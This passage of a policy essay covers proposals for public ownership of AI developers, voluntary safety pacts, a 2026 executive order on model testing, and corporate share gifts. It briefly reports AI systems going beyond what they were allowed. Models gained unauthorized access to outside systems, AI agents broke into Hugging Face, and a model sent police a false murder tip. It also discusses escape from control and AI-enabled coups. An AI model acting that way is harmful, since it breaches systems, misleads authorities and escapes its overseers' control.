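The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also suggests that factors other than ownership make a rescue likely. Lenders expected the government to support the companies because of their special legal status and their importance to the housing market. In the same crisis, the government rescued banks and insurers it had held no shares in. If the government depended on OpenAI for defense work, or feared for the banks that had lent to the company, it would have stronger reasons to save it than a $62.5 billion stake. But half-ownership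 that funded a yearly payment to every household would itself be a stronger reason than the smaller stake, because a collapse would cut those payments.

A law could forbid the fund from buying more shares in a failing company, lending to it or guaranteeing its debts. But Congress could repeal that law in an emergency, and lenders would know this. Limiting how much any bank may lend to one developer would probably do more to prevent a bailout, because the government could then more safely let the developer fail.

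### Ownership and power over superintelligence

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wanted the public's shares to carry voting rights as well as financial returns. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that government stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook.

Shareholder votes are a slow way to control an AI system. Shareholders elect directors, and directors appoint the chief executive and approve major decisions, but managers decide day to day which models to train and how to use them. A developer could finish a dangerous model and start using it internally between two board meetings. To intervene in time, public directors would need their own technical staff, immediate access to information and the right to stop a training run. A law could give a regulator all of these without the government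 owning any shares. If a superintelligent system escaped its developer's control, owning the developer would not help the government regain control of the system.

Avi-Yonah accepts much of this argument and concludes that the proposed stock tax is too weak. He would add a golden share, which would let the government control certain decisions directly. If that were not enough, he would regulate AI companies as public utilities. American regulators used this approach in the early 20th century to set prices and continuously supervise companies in industries such as electricity and railways.

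David Sacks feared instead that the state would gain too much control. He wrote that nationalizing AI would speed up the "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", Fortune (2026) reported. Under the Sanders bill, whoever controlled the fund would hold half the votes at every large AI company.

The choice of that person or body matters because of the danger of AI-enabled coups, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described in 2025. Public directors could make a coup harder if Congress, the states and other institutions each chose some of them, because a conspirator would have to deceive or win over several groups. Directors who all owed their jobs to the president could make a coup easier by getting the White House early access and keeping quiet about what they found.

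Citizens could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could fund itself from AI profits would need its people less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose rulers are funded by oil money and can ignore the public.

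The evidence on oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. A country with strong institutions might therefore handle AI income well, but AI, unlike oil, could weaken those institutions by replacing the people who staff them. A government that relied on AI taxes would face the same temptation as one that relied on dividends.

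Giving shares directly to individuals would protect them somewhat better than a government fund would, because a hostile legislature could not cancel their legal title merely by leaving a payment out of the budget. However, millions of small shareholders would rarely vote together, so they would have little control over the companies. Their property rights would also depend on courts, which a ruler with an obedient AI police force might ignore.

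Sanders and Schneier would leave the companies in private hands, tax them, and have public institutions build competing AI models. They point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. Apertus does not match the leading models, but it is far more transparent. A public model one or two generations behind could keep prices down and give people an alternative to the large companies, but it could not restrain whoever first had superintelligence. It would also conflict with public shareholding, because a government that owned shares in the developers would lose money on them whenever its own model forced the developers to cut prices.

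## Safety rules by agreement, June to November 2026

The Trump administration and AI developers reached agreements on safety in 2026, while plans for public shareholding made little progress. In June the president invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to check their own models. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither gives the public any shares.

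### The June executive order

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. His administration seems to have become more cautious after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, which attackers with such a tool could exploit before anyone fixed them. Anthropic held back the release and shared a preview with 150 participants in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

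A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each of the most capable models. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

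The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, establishes this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, helps develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
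3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government, so that they can strengthen their defenses.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

The order's 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although Breaking Defense and others described them as the period before public release. If the partners then needed another month, the public would wait about 60 days. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the May draft, thought developers could comply with the 30-day limit without delaying new models, but that is true only if they would have spent the time on their own tests anyway.

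The order gives the government no power to block a model. Developers can refuse to hand one over, but they can't refuse the NSA's label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA assigns the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

It also rules out using the new process as a basis for compulsory licensing, but officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. The wording is narrower than the ban on compulsory reviews that one expert read into it in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues.

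Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, called the order a promising step but warned that a developer in a hurry could skip the process and that secret criteria are hard to prepare for. Companies also might not know which agency to deal with, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already been testing models for national security risks. Her colleague Raul Brens Jr. noted that the government had taken about two months to organize its response to Mythos and doubted that 30 days would be enough.

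The process covers only hacking and has no test for biological weapons or loss of human control, two of the four dangers in Dario Amodei's June proposals. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Another contributor, Jen Roberts, expected early access to models to give the United States an offensive advantage. A software flaw can be more useful to the NSA if nobody fixes it, though the order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.

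### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, more than a month before the 1 August deadline for agencies to design the new process.

The order left OpenAI free to refuse, but the company had good reasons to agree. The administration had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI was also discussing a government stake with the White House, and it benefits from federal help with land, permits and power. In July Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government.

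Neither side appears to have published the test results or a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented any harm. A compulsory system would have restricted OpenAI more, but it could have given the company a published standard to meet and a way to appeal.

### What the six companies signed

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorized access, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Altman and Elon Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia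 played down the danger.

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House on 29 September. Six people signed the Accord for their companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for SpaceXAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also came. Neither company signed the Accord, although both train AI models.

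The text is one page long and consists mainly of four layers of checks. The right-hand column of this table lists questions that published accounts of the Accord do not answer.

| Layer | What each company should do | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results should stop training or a release? |
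| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Can the team delay a release if managers object? |
| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator judge whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what may they see, and who reads the findings? |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes problems | How independent can directors be if a founder can replace them? |

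The last question matters most at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes and so chooses the directors who would oversee him. OpenAI's board answers to the OpenAI Foundation, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so committees at those two companies may find it easier to disagree with a chief executive.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them either way.

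The system resembles risk management at large banks, where one team runs the controls, others check them and a committee of directors oversees them all. Banks also have government examiners who can demand documents and order changes, but the Accord has no equivalent. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports any penalty, deadline or duty to publish. A company could therefore wait until 2028 to hold its first audit and keep the result secret while still claiming to honor the agreement.

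Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". It might also have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely told customers or investors it had independent audits could be sued for deceiving them. That risk would discourage false claims about audits, but it would not improve a weak audit.

The Accord does not appear to mention public ownership either. The companies gave up no shares, and Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. The safety part of the partnership has therefore proceeded separately from the plans to share profits, and how much the public benefits from it depends on how well the companies keep their commitments.

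### "Super Intelligence" and the case against regulation

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He asked Congress to adopt the new term because the president can decide what federal agencies call a technology but cannot rewrite laws that use the older term.

Despite its name, therefore, the Accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell.

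Vice President JD Vance used the event to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Two weeks earlier he had questioned why the companies were asking for regulation at all. He called their efforts a "Trojan horse", Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

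His suspicion has some basis, since expensive rules can protect large companies from small competitors. Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting this, though the company had backed a law that exempted smaller developers. An agreement among the largest companies can have the same effect. Under the Accord, six of the industry's most powerful companies will meet to write its standards without any small developers or members of the public present.

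### Responses to the Accord

Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Investors and founders at a technology conference in San Francisco were delighted with the hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that the main danger is that self-regulation will fail and force the government to act only after the damage is done. He cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans did not trust AI executives, whom the Accord puts in charge.

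Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Keeping such a model private avoids some risks, but it also avoids the June order, because the order's 30-day period begins only when a developer plans to share the model with partners. The Accord's internal controls, however, apply during training.

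Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force" in early October. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads the group and that it includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had earlier favored putting donated AI shares into children's accounts. If companies donated the shares, he would be dealing with both the shares and the safety of the companies that issued them, the conflict of interest that critics of public stakes fear.

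State governments have continued to act on their own. In November California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The administration has resisted some state rules, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

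The six companies already face stricter rules abroad. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold there to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $12 billion for a company with $400 billion in revenue. China reviews many AI services before release, for political content as well as safety. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even though his summit with Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

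### Are voluntary rules faster?

Supporters of voluntary rules can reasonably argue that they take effect faster than legislation. The European law took more than three years to pass after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for general AI models started a year later. The GPT-5.6 delay came 24 days after Trump signed the June order. Kit Conklin, another of deBlanc-Knowles's contributors, thought a voluntary framework would help the government understand new risks without slowing down American companies.

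However, companies often keep such promises only in part. Sixteen of them made similar commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored these companies on public evidence of compliance, and the average was only slightly more than half of the available points. For protecting models from theft, it was 17 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so the scores are probably too low. The public has the same difficulty with the Accord, since it can't credit companies for work they don't disclose.

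### What the companies have done since

The clearest progress has been in outside assessment. On 15 October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

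OpenAI followed in mid-November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can learn far more than outsiders normally do, but they have no power to stop a release. A developer could presumably end the arrangement because it is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. It is also unclear how much the Accord contributed, since METR had already investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August, before anyone signed. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced comparable access.

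The record on internal teams is more troubling. Ten days after the Accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns. Even if the company is right, its staff may now be more reluctant to report problems to the outside assessors who depend on them.

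On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, an incident covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Accord would not have shortened that delay, because it apparently sets no deadline for telling the people affected.

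Board oversight is the hardest layer for outsiders to check. OpenAI has had a safety committee of directors since 2024, so the Accord partly describes what OpenAI was already doing. None of the six companies appears to have published a report from such a committee since September.

### When the Pentagon punished Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The two sides later fell out because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation comes from laws intended to keep out suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems.

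The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, so Anthropic remained designated a supply chain risk despite its win in California.

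The government has a serious argument, because elected officials are responsible for the armed forces and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not change or withdraw a tool during an operation. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from another company. The designation went further, because it can also affect contractors who want to use Claude in their military work.

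The appeals ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Accord, which Amodei signed four days later. The Accord calls for developers to keep monitoring their models while customers use them and to prevent unintended behavior. A developer that can do this has some influence over its models after delivery, which the court accepted as a reason to distrust a supplier. A military contract could solve the problem by specifying what the developer may change and when. Without such terms, one part of the government could punish a company for precautions that another part had asked it to take.

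The dispute did not ruin Anthropic. The contract was worth less than 2 percent of the revenue the company expected in the second quarter of 2026, and investors bought $93.5 billion of its shares in November while the designation stood. A smaller developer, or one that relied on the government for most of its sales, would find it much harder to insist on limits. Voluntary safety rules therefore work only if companies can afford to say no, including to the government.

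### The competing bills in Congress

Several proposals would replace voluntary checks with law, though they disagree about how much power the government should have.

The toughest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Hawley and Blumenthal treat public ownership as a way to control a dangerous technology, whereas OpenAI proposed its fund as a way to share the profits.

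According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Companies prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but overriding state laws would reduce protection if the federal rule is weak. California already requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

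On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

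The court requirement is a retreat from Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block a model if tests showed unacceptable risks. Suppose a test found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but there was no evidence that anyone planned to. The risk would probably be unacceptable, yet a judge might not consider it imminent. But a court would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them for political reasons, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. A law could keep the court requirement but lower the standard of proof, or let the government impose a short delay while the judge decides.

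None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong legislation much more likely than before, but such legislation would still need the signature of a president who prefers to let the companies police themselves.

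## Companies give shares themselves, October to December 2026

Two companies promised to give away shares while Congress debated how to regulate AI developers. Anthropic announced a fund for public benefit on 18 October 2026. The next day Elon Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI. Neither gift makes the government a shareholder, so the companies avoided most of the legal obstacles to OpenAI's 5 percent offer.

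### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would put 5 percent of its shares into the fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, possibly including workers harmed by AI. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

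The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. It is neither a charity nor a state fund, and no member of the public owns part of it or has a right to a payment. Anthropic chose an LLC so that it could switch between kinds of giving. An LLC can pay anyone or invest in a business, without having to show, as a charity must, that each payment serves a charitable purpose.

An LLC is also exempt from rules that protect the public. Federal tax law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year and publish a list of its grants, while Anthropic's fund could pay out nothing for a decade. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves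 Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Putting shares into a wholly owned LLC costs shareholders nothing at first, because the company is in effect holding its own stock. Suppose a company worth $100 has 100 shares, of which investors hold 95 and the fund holds 5. The investors still own the full $100, because they own the company that owns the fund. If the fund gives its 5 shares to a charity, the investors' stake falls to $95. The public therefore starts to benefit, and shareholders start to bear the cost, when the shares or the money from selling them leave the fund.

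### Approval, votes and value

EconoTimes reported that, as of 21 October, Anthropic still needed stockholders' approval. It has since put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund. That suggests stockholders approved the plan before the November IPO, although the company does not appear to have announced a vote.

Class N shares normally carry no votes, and Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, would probably prevent the fund from voting them even if they did. The law bars a company from voting its own shares, including those held by a corporation it controls, because managers could otherwise use the company's property to keep themselves in office. The fund is an LLC rather than a corporation, but in *Speiser v. Baker* (1987) a Delaware court applied the rule according to its purpose rather than the formal structure.

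The shares could gain votes once they leave the fund. Class N stock generally becomes ordinary voting stock when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party, according to Anthropic's registration statement. A university or charity that received the shares would then have one vote per share, though the founders could still outvote it. Recipients do not always cast their own votes, however. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to IPO documents described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

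At the 3 December price of $118.86, the fund's shares were worth $101 billion, more than Alaska's fund held in June. That is over 5 percent of the $1.57 trillion valuation reported the same day, which seems to use the narrower share count. If the fund sold 4 percent of its holding each year, it could pay a token dividend of $12 to each US resident or provide substantial relief of about $4,000 to each of 1 million displaced workers.

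Anthropic had not disclosed who would run its public benefit fund, who would receive money or when payments would start. It promised details of the governance and valuation thresholds "in coming months", along with a public-benefit report, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation will not settle these questions. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought its filings left it wide leeway to decide how to measure success. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the company balances profit and mission, so a laid-off worker who thought the fund should have helped could not.

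### How the stake would grow

*Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, pointed out that the growth rule can be read in two ways. Each 50 percent rise might start from the previous threshold, so that the steps compound, or each step might equal half of the original baseline.

| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's stake if the steps compound | Fund's stake if every step is half the baseline |
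|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% (1 step) | 7% (1 step) |
| 2 times | 7% (1 step) | 9% (2 steps) |
| 5 times | 11% (3 steps) | 21% (8 steps) |
| 10 times | 15% (5 steps) | 41% (18 steps) |

If the steps compound, the fifth comes at 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 times the baseline, and the sixth at about 11.4 times. A tenfold rise therefore includes five steps, which add 10 percentage points to the original 5. If each step is instead a fixed half of the baseline, a tenfold rise includes 18 steps, which add 36 points. The table assumes that the board grants every step and that nothing else dilutes the fund.

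The compounding version is more plausible, because under the other one, growth would eventually leave the other shareholders worse off. If the company is worth *x* times the baseline and every step is half the baseline, the fund owns roughly 0.05 + 0.04(*x* − 1) of it. Everyone else's shares are then worth (0.99 − 0.04*x*)*x* times the baseline. Their value peaks at about 6.1 times the baseline, when the company is worth 12.4 times the baseline, then falls until the fund owns everything at almost 25 times. With compounding, the other owners of a company that had grown tenfold would hold 85 percent of it, worth 8.5 times the baseline, and would still gain from more growth.

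The first threshold depends on the undisclosed baseline valuation. If the baseline is the $965 billion valuation from May 2026, the company had already passed the first threshold of about $1.45 trillion at its IPO price. If it is the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation, the first threshold would be $2.25 trillion. It is also unclear whether money raised by selling new shares counts as a rise in value.

Like the Windfall Clause, the rule would devote a larger fraction to the public as the company became more successful. But a company that signed the clause would owe the money, whereas Anthropic's board can decline any step. At a valuation of $2.25 trillion, one step would be worth $45 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, which makes the board more independent of the founders than most, though not answerable to the public.

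### What "roughly 20 percent" includes

Anthropic also says that about 20 percent of its shares will go to public purposes, most of them outside the fund. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and the company matches some employees' donations.

The founders own around 9 percent of the fully diluted company, and their pledge accounts for about 7.5 percentage points. The fund adds 5 points, which leaves roughly 7.5 for the employees' gifts and the company's match. At the early December price, the founders' pledged shares were worth about $160 billion, considerably more than the fund's.

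*You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who called Anthropic's move "really the better version of the giving pledge". The Giving Pledge is a legally non-binding promise by billionaires to donate at least half of their wealth. The comparison fits the founders, who can choose the causes and may take decades to pay, so the public does not own 20 percent of Anthropic in the way Alaskans own their fund. One advantage is that the founders and the fund can help people in any country.

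OpenAI's example suggests that money from such holdings may reach people slowly. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was probably worth about $187 billion after the March 2026 funding round. That month, the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in medical research, responses to AI's economic effects and other programs, EconoTimes reported. One billion dollars is about 0.5 percent of the stake's value. At that rate, Anthropic's fund would distribute around $500 million a year.

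### A SpaceX share for every child

Musk's gift goes through Trump Accounts. Michael and Susan Dell set the precedent in December 2025, when they promised $6.25 billion, in cash rather than shares, or $250 for each of 25 million children. Their money is mainly for children aged 10 or under who live outside especially wealthy areas and were born too early to get the Treasury's $1,000 deposit for newborns.

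Musk first promised one SpaceX share to each child. The country has about 72 million children, and the shares had last closed at $146.03, so Diamandis put the gift at $10.5 billion, or 1.5 percent of Musk's 4.8 billion shares. In late November the pledge doubled to two shares a child, worth about $18 billion in total, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* explains that one share would come from Musk and the other from SpaceX. The share price had fallen by then, and each child's two shares were worth about $255.

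*Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX will issue new stock for its half, so all its shareholders will bear the cost. Musk owns 4.8 billion shares, so 72 million new ones would reduce each existing shareholder's stake by less than 1.5 percent, or under $15 for an investor with $1,000 of stock. But Musk has spoken of a share for every child "every year", and repeated gifts would dilute their stakes further. His matching shares will come later, because an agreement made for SpaceX's IPO stops him from transferring stock until June 2027.

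It is uncertain how many children will benefit. SpaceX promised a share for every *active* account (Open Magazine, *SpaceX to Give One Share to Millions of US Children*). The Treasury automatically enrolled more than 60 million children on 1 October, but families claimed fewer than 1 percent of those accounts in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). In December Musk urged parents to claim the accounts and hoped to distribute the first shares within about a week, but SpaceX had still not explained whether unclaimed accounts would count (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*).

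If only the roughly 6 million children whose families had signed up by July received both shares, the gift would be worth about $1.5 billion instead of $18 billion. Many of the children left out would probably be poor.

The donated stock is also locked for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first, Diamandis reports. The lock implies that a child will own SpaceX shares directly, even though Trump Accounts otherwise hold only index funds. It is unclear how SpaceX will satisfy the rule that gifts to a whole group of children must come from charities or governments.

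Diamandis argues that ownership is better than a government check because "a paycheck gets spent" while shares can keep growing. That is a good reason to give shares to a child whose family can already pay its bills, but shares would do little for a family whose main earner loses a job to AI next year. One share a year from birth would leave an 18-year-old with 18 shares, worth about $2,300 at the late-November price. The whole amount would depend on SpaceX, whose share price fell by roughly an eighth between Musk's two promises.

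The shares are also imprecise insurance against AI. If SpaceX's AI division fell behind while OpenAI or Anthropic took over much of the economy, the children would gain little.

### Trump's data-center dividend

In a 21 October post quoted by Diamandis, President Trump called for companies that build data centers to pay a "dividend" to the host community "and/or individuals within the community", but he gave no amount. By early November he had not issued an executive order to carry out the idea.

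This dividend would be a fee for hosting a data center rather than a return on shares, and the owner would owe it whether it made a profit or a loss. It resembles the property taxes that many local governments already collect from data centers, and a company could pay it by handing back part of what it had saved through state tax breaks.

The payments might be large for a small town and nothing for everyone else. If a company paid $10 million a year to a county of 10,000 people, each resident would receive $1,000, as much as Alaska's basic dividend in 2026. The same money spread over the whole country would be 3 cents per person. Neighbors have a stronger claim than other Americans to compensation for noise, water use and new power lines, but they are no more likely to lose their jobs to AI.

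A local payment also benefits the company, because residents who expect a check may be less inclined to oppose a data center that needs local approval. The idea is therefore more useful for getting data centers built than for distributing the gains from superintelligence.

### Private gifts compared with a public fund

The schemes differ most in how much control the donor keeps.

| Scheme | Who decides | Who benefits | Can the donor withdraw it? |
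|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board | Whomever Anthropic chooses, in any country | Yes, until the shares or money leave the fund |
| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Causes the founder chooses | Probably, until the donation is complete |
| SpaceX shares | Musk and SpaceX's board | American children with accounts | Future gifts, yes; shares already in a child's account, no |
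| Dell gift | The Dells, within the rules for Trump Accounts | 25 million children | Not once the money is in the accounts |
| Data-center dividend | Companies and local officials, unless a law sets the terms | People near data centers | Depends on the contract |
| Public fund created by law | Legislators, and any trustees they appoint | Everyone the law covers | Donors, no; legislators could cut payments or close the fund |

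A shareholding inside a wholly owned company is the easiest of these to reverse. Anthropic could in principle close the fund and cancel its shares, which would spare the other owners any later dilution. It has no pressing need to do so, since it kept about $117 billion from its November share sales and had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September, according to Zinner. A company short of money would have a much stronger incentive. Anthropic could make a reversal less likely by moving the shares to an independent trust or charity, but it would then lose the flexibility that led it to choose an LLC.

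SpaceX's gift is smaller but harder to take back. Once a share is in an account, it belongs to the child, and neither Musk nor Congress can redirect it as easily as legislators can reduce a dividend. The gift also avoids the argument over who should run a national fund. But nobody can later move the money to the families who need it most.

The government owns none of these shares, so it does not profit as a shareholder when it approves a model or a rocket launch. Tens of millions of families would have a small financial stake in SpaceX's success, but $255 a child is probably too little to change how parents vote on regulation.

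The gifts are also small compared with the wages they might have to replace. Diamandis added Musk's original $10.5 billion to $75 billion for Anthropic's fund and found that the total equaled about two days of Americans' pay and benefits. With Musk's doubled pledge and the December value of Anthropic's shares, the total is around $119 billion, or just under three days' worth. A public fund that received 5 percent of each developer would also be small compared with wages, but a legislature could raise the developers' contribution by law, while nobody can require Anthropic or Musk to give more.

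### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Public ownership of AI companies does not seem to have been a major issue, so the result is not a clear mandate for it.

The new majority gives supporters of a public fund more ways to pursue one. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, which could force companies to disclose offers they have so far discussed in private. Bernie Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles labor, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. But his stock tax would have to go through other committees, and the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House.

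Democrats could use budget reconciliation to pass a tax in the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require many Republicans to support a tax that their party has opposed.

A narrower law, authorizing the Treasury to accept donated shares, hold them and pay out the proceeds, has a better chance of passing. Trump has favored the general idea, and Democrats could ask for independent trustees in return for their support. But the law would bring in nothing unless companies donated, and Anthropic and SpaceX could now cite their own programs if the government asked them for shares.

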